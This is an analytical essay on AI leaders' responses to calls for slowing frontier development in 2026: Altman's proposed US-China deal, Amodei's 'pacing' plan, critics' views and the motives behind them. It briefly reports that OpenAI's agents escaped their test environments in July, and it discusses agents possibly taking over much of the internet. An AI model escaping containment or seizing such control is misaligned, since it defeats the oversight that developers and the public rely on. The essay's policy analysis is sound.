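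The public paid more attention to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His first post received 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that many researchers did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%.

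In that post, Coxon described a race between two companies in San Francisco, as the pause letter had in 2023, and did not mention a foreign rival. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower progress within a week, and each had to decide what to do about China.

### Altman's one-page deal

On September 11, before Amodei had published anything, *Fortune* asked Altman whether a slowdown could extend to competition with China. He said Presidents Trump and Xi would deserve a joint Nobel Peace Prize if they agreed on shared standards and testing. Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, reports that Altman thought the deal could fit on one page.

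The first part of the page would set rules for developing, testing and monitoring a model that both countries must meet before going further. The second would let the countries, or an international body, check that both were following the rules and that neither was "running away" with too much power. Altman thought a ban on recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

The reason he gave was that each government fears the other will reach superintelligence first, and that neither should risk losing control of AI in order to win. In his 2024 article, he warned about authoritarian governments with powerful AI, but here the danger was that either country, including the United States, could gain too much power over the other.

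Altman's proposal is close to what he told the Senate and the Beijing conference in 2023, so he did not invent it to calm people after Coxon's resignation. But he did tailor it to Trump, who has often said that he deserves the Nobel Peace Prize, and Xi was about to visit Washington. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, notes reports that Altman would attend the state dinner for Xi.

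Altman also made the deal sound easier than it is. Even if the rules fit on a page, inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, and they can find data centers now, but they can't see what the chips inside are training.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and a group of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's agents but greater abilities might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

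He called his plan pacing, meaning that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. It has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
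3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Parekh (2026) summarizes the details in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, a newsletter on the AI industry. Amodei prefers checkpoints for the second step. For example, if a model can break out of the isolated environments in which companies test software, its developer would have to prove that the model is well aligned before releasing it. He lists four possible agreements with Beijing for the third step. He considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible, but thinks testing before release through a global standards body would be hard to enforce. He considers a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the arms treaties of the 1970s, barely possible, and a full pause unlikely soon.

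In June, Amodei had treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would shut out autocracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Now an agreement with Beijing was one of his three steps. But he kept every restriction he had asked for earlier, including the ban on selling chips and chipmaking tools to China, and told CBS News that week that he had "a hawkish position on China".

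He kept them because his plan depends on them. He argues that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, so the lead should be as large as possible. In most of the companies' earlier texts, competition with China was a reason to build faster, but here it limits how much they can slow down.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger, but he estimates the American lead at six to 12 months. If American companies slowed down by 18 months while China kept its pace, China would be ahead for at least the last six months. He therefore needs either an agreement with Beijing, which he considers difficult, or export controls that extend the lead to the 12 to 24 months Anthropic has predicted. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second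 place, and proposes threatening to cut off trade until China agrees to slow down too.

### How the other leaders responded

Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all endorsed the plan by that Saturday night. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). The next day he added that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety rules, and that companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting. Musk posted, "Dario is right" (Prior, 2026, *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*). Hassabis thought that the details needed work but that the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

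None of these endorsements committed anyone to a date or a limit. Musk's is the most surprising, because he had spent the year warning that China would soon have more computing power than anyone else, which is a reason to worry about slowing down. He didn't explain how he reconciled the two views.

Zuckerberg rejected calls for a coordinated approach, writing on September 16 that every laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it secure, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also urged companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement. Later that month he told NBC News that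 there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

He doesn't mention China in either report, although the obvious argument against slowing down was that China would benefit, and Meta had used versions of that argument since 2018. He may have left it out because Trump was already making it. He may also have seen that people frightened by Coxon's posts wanted to hear about safety.

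Two days after Amodei's essay, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the president's view that "whoever wins with AI wins". Trump then posted that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President Vance, suspicious for another reason, told reporters that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing as Trump insists he's not downplaying* (2026).

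### The Accord and the training delay

That fall, the White House moved somewhat closer to the companies' position. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline is far less than the shared rules Altman had described, but by setting one up, the White House treated China as a government that shares a problem with America.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dealt with the companies themselves. Anthropic had accepted outside evaluators, and in his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry." Advocating such steps is weaker than requiring them, and Amodei still asked for a law making outside evaluators compulsory. But the administration that had dismissed guardrails in September now backed one of the plan's central ideas.

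Amodei published the second essay on November 30. He asked for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, compulsory testing, outside evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one.

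Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve security and alignment while smaller research projects continued. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The essay barely changes the claim about autocracy. Amodei wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gave was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he said he would support a pause if it was global, included China and could be verified, but warned against delays by America alone. Anthropic had just announced its own six-week delay. This is consistent with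 his warning, since one company can wait that long without America losing its lead, but it shows how short a delay he thinks is safe without an agreement.

### A gift to China, or too little

Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win in AI either by producing the open model everyone builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. Checkpoints depend on someone being able to withdraw a dangerous model, which isn't possible with an open one. Leavy notes that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. If Washington discourages American open models, developing countries will build on Chinese ones.

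The point about open models is fair, and it would matter most if the rules applied to models well below the frontier. Amodei has not explained how a developer could release a frontier model openly under his checkpoints. The point about superintelligence is weaker. Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, so the plan would give China an advantage if Washington misjudged the size of that lead or companies kept to the limits after it was gone. Leavy also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it, which Amodei doubts.

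Other critics think Amodei proposes far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that nobody will learn how to align superintelligence in a year or two. Lifland thinks the world needs a slowdown of many years, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He therefore argues that America should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If Beijing insisted on racing anyway, he thinks America should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

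The AI Futures Project also estimated how much time each measure would gain. "Full automation" in the table means AI that can do all AI research work as well as the best human researchers can.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Two to three days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About two weeks before full automation of AI research |
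| 60-to-90-day waiting period for every new model | About two months before full automation of AI research |

The six-week delay gains so little because research continues in the meantime, and the training run can use better methods when it starts. These figures come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. But even if it were ten times too low, the delay would gain less than five weeks. The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to act alone than of a real slowdown.

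Lifland and Leavy disagree mostly about how China would respond to a pause. Lifland thinks it could persuade Beijing that America takes the danger seriously, while Leavy expects China to use the time to get ahead. No American government has offered China a pause, so the hotline and the commerce ministry's attack on Amodei don't show who is right.

### Four explanations and the dates

New evidence of danger explains the timing of Amodei's change fairly well. The two developments he named both dated from the summer. He had been moving in this direction for months. Fudan University describes a report in which Anthropic, before releasing Mythos Preview, proposed that leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause training. In June Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable "in the last few months", citing Mythos Preview as his main example. Altman had told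 reporters in July that he supported legislation to slow AI. Coxon's resignation therefore can't have given either man the idea.

But the resignation probably affected when they spoke and how strongly. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, but Amodei didn't call for an industry-wide slowdown until September, four days after Coxon's posts. He may have been waiting for the investigators' findings, published in late August, or needed to reassure his own staff. Public pressure doesn't explain the content of his plan, because nobody alarmed by Coxon was asking for a chip ban. It also didn't sway Zuckerberg, who faced the same public.

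A desire to please Washington explains the framing in 2025 better than in 2026. In September 2026 the president rejected a slowdown and the vice president mocked the companies for asking to be regulated, so Amodei gained little with the administration by proposing one. But the midterm elections were two months away, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was calling for urgent action. Amodei has also been open about fitting his requests to what politics allows. In June he wrote that his earlier, milder policies "have felt like all that was possible", so his requests in earlier years are an unreliable guide to how worried he was then.

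In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues for self-interest as the explanation. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but argues that every proposal in the plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, since they could earn much more by joining the company. The banking supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are effective because the law puts them in the banks. Karpf compares evaluators without such backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. This objection applies less to the November essay, in which Amodei asked for a law requiring evaluators.

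Whether a slowdown benefits the leader depends on its design. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another. If neither may go beyond the leader's current level for six months, the second catches up. If both must spend an extra month testing each new model, the first stays about four months ahead. The 2023 letter proposed a six-month pause. Altman, who was ahead, opposed it, while Musk, who stood to gain from it, signed. Amodei's plan is closer to the extra testing. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

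Zuckerberg's refusal fits this pattern too. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) reads it as the response of a company still trying to catch up. Musk's endorsement is harder to explain, since xAI was also behind and a plan that preserves everyone's position would keep it there. But his three-word endorsement doesn't commit him to anything, and he can drop it if the plan ever binds him.

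Anthropic's training delay doesn't fit the pattern either, because it didn't depend on competitors waiting too. If self-interest were the whole explanation, Anthropic would have made that a condition. The timing weakens this evidence a little, because Anthropic announced the delay when a slower schedule could no longer lower its IPO price. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public on November 19, according to the Associated Press, and announced the delay 11 days later.
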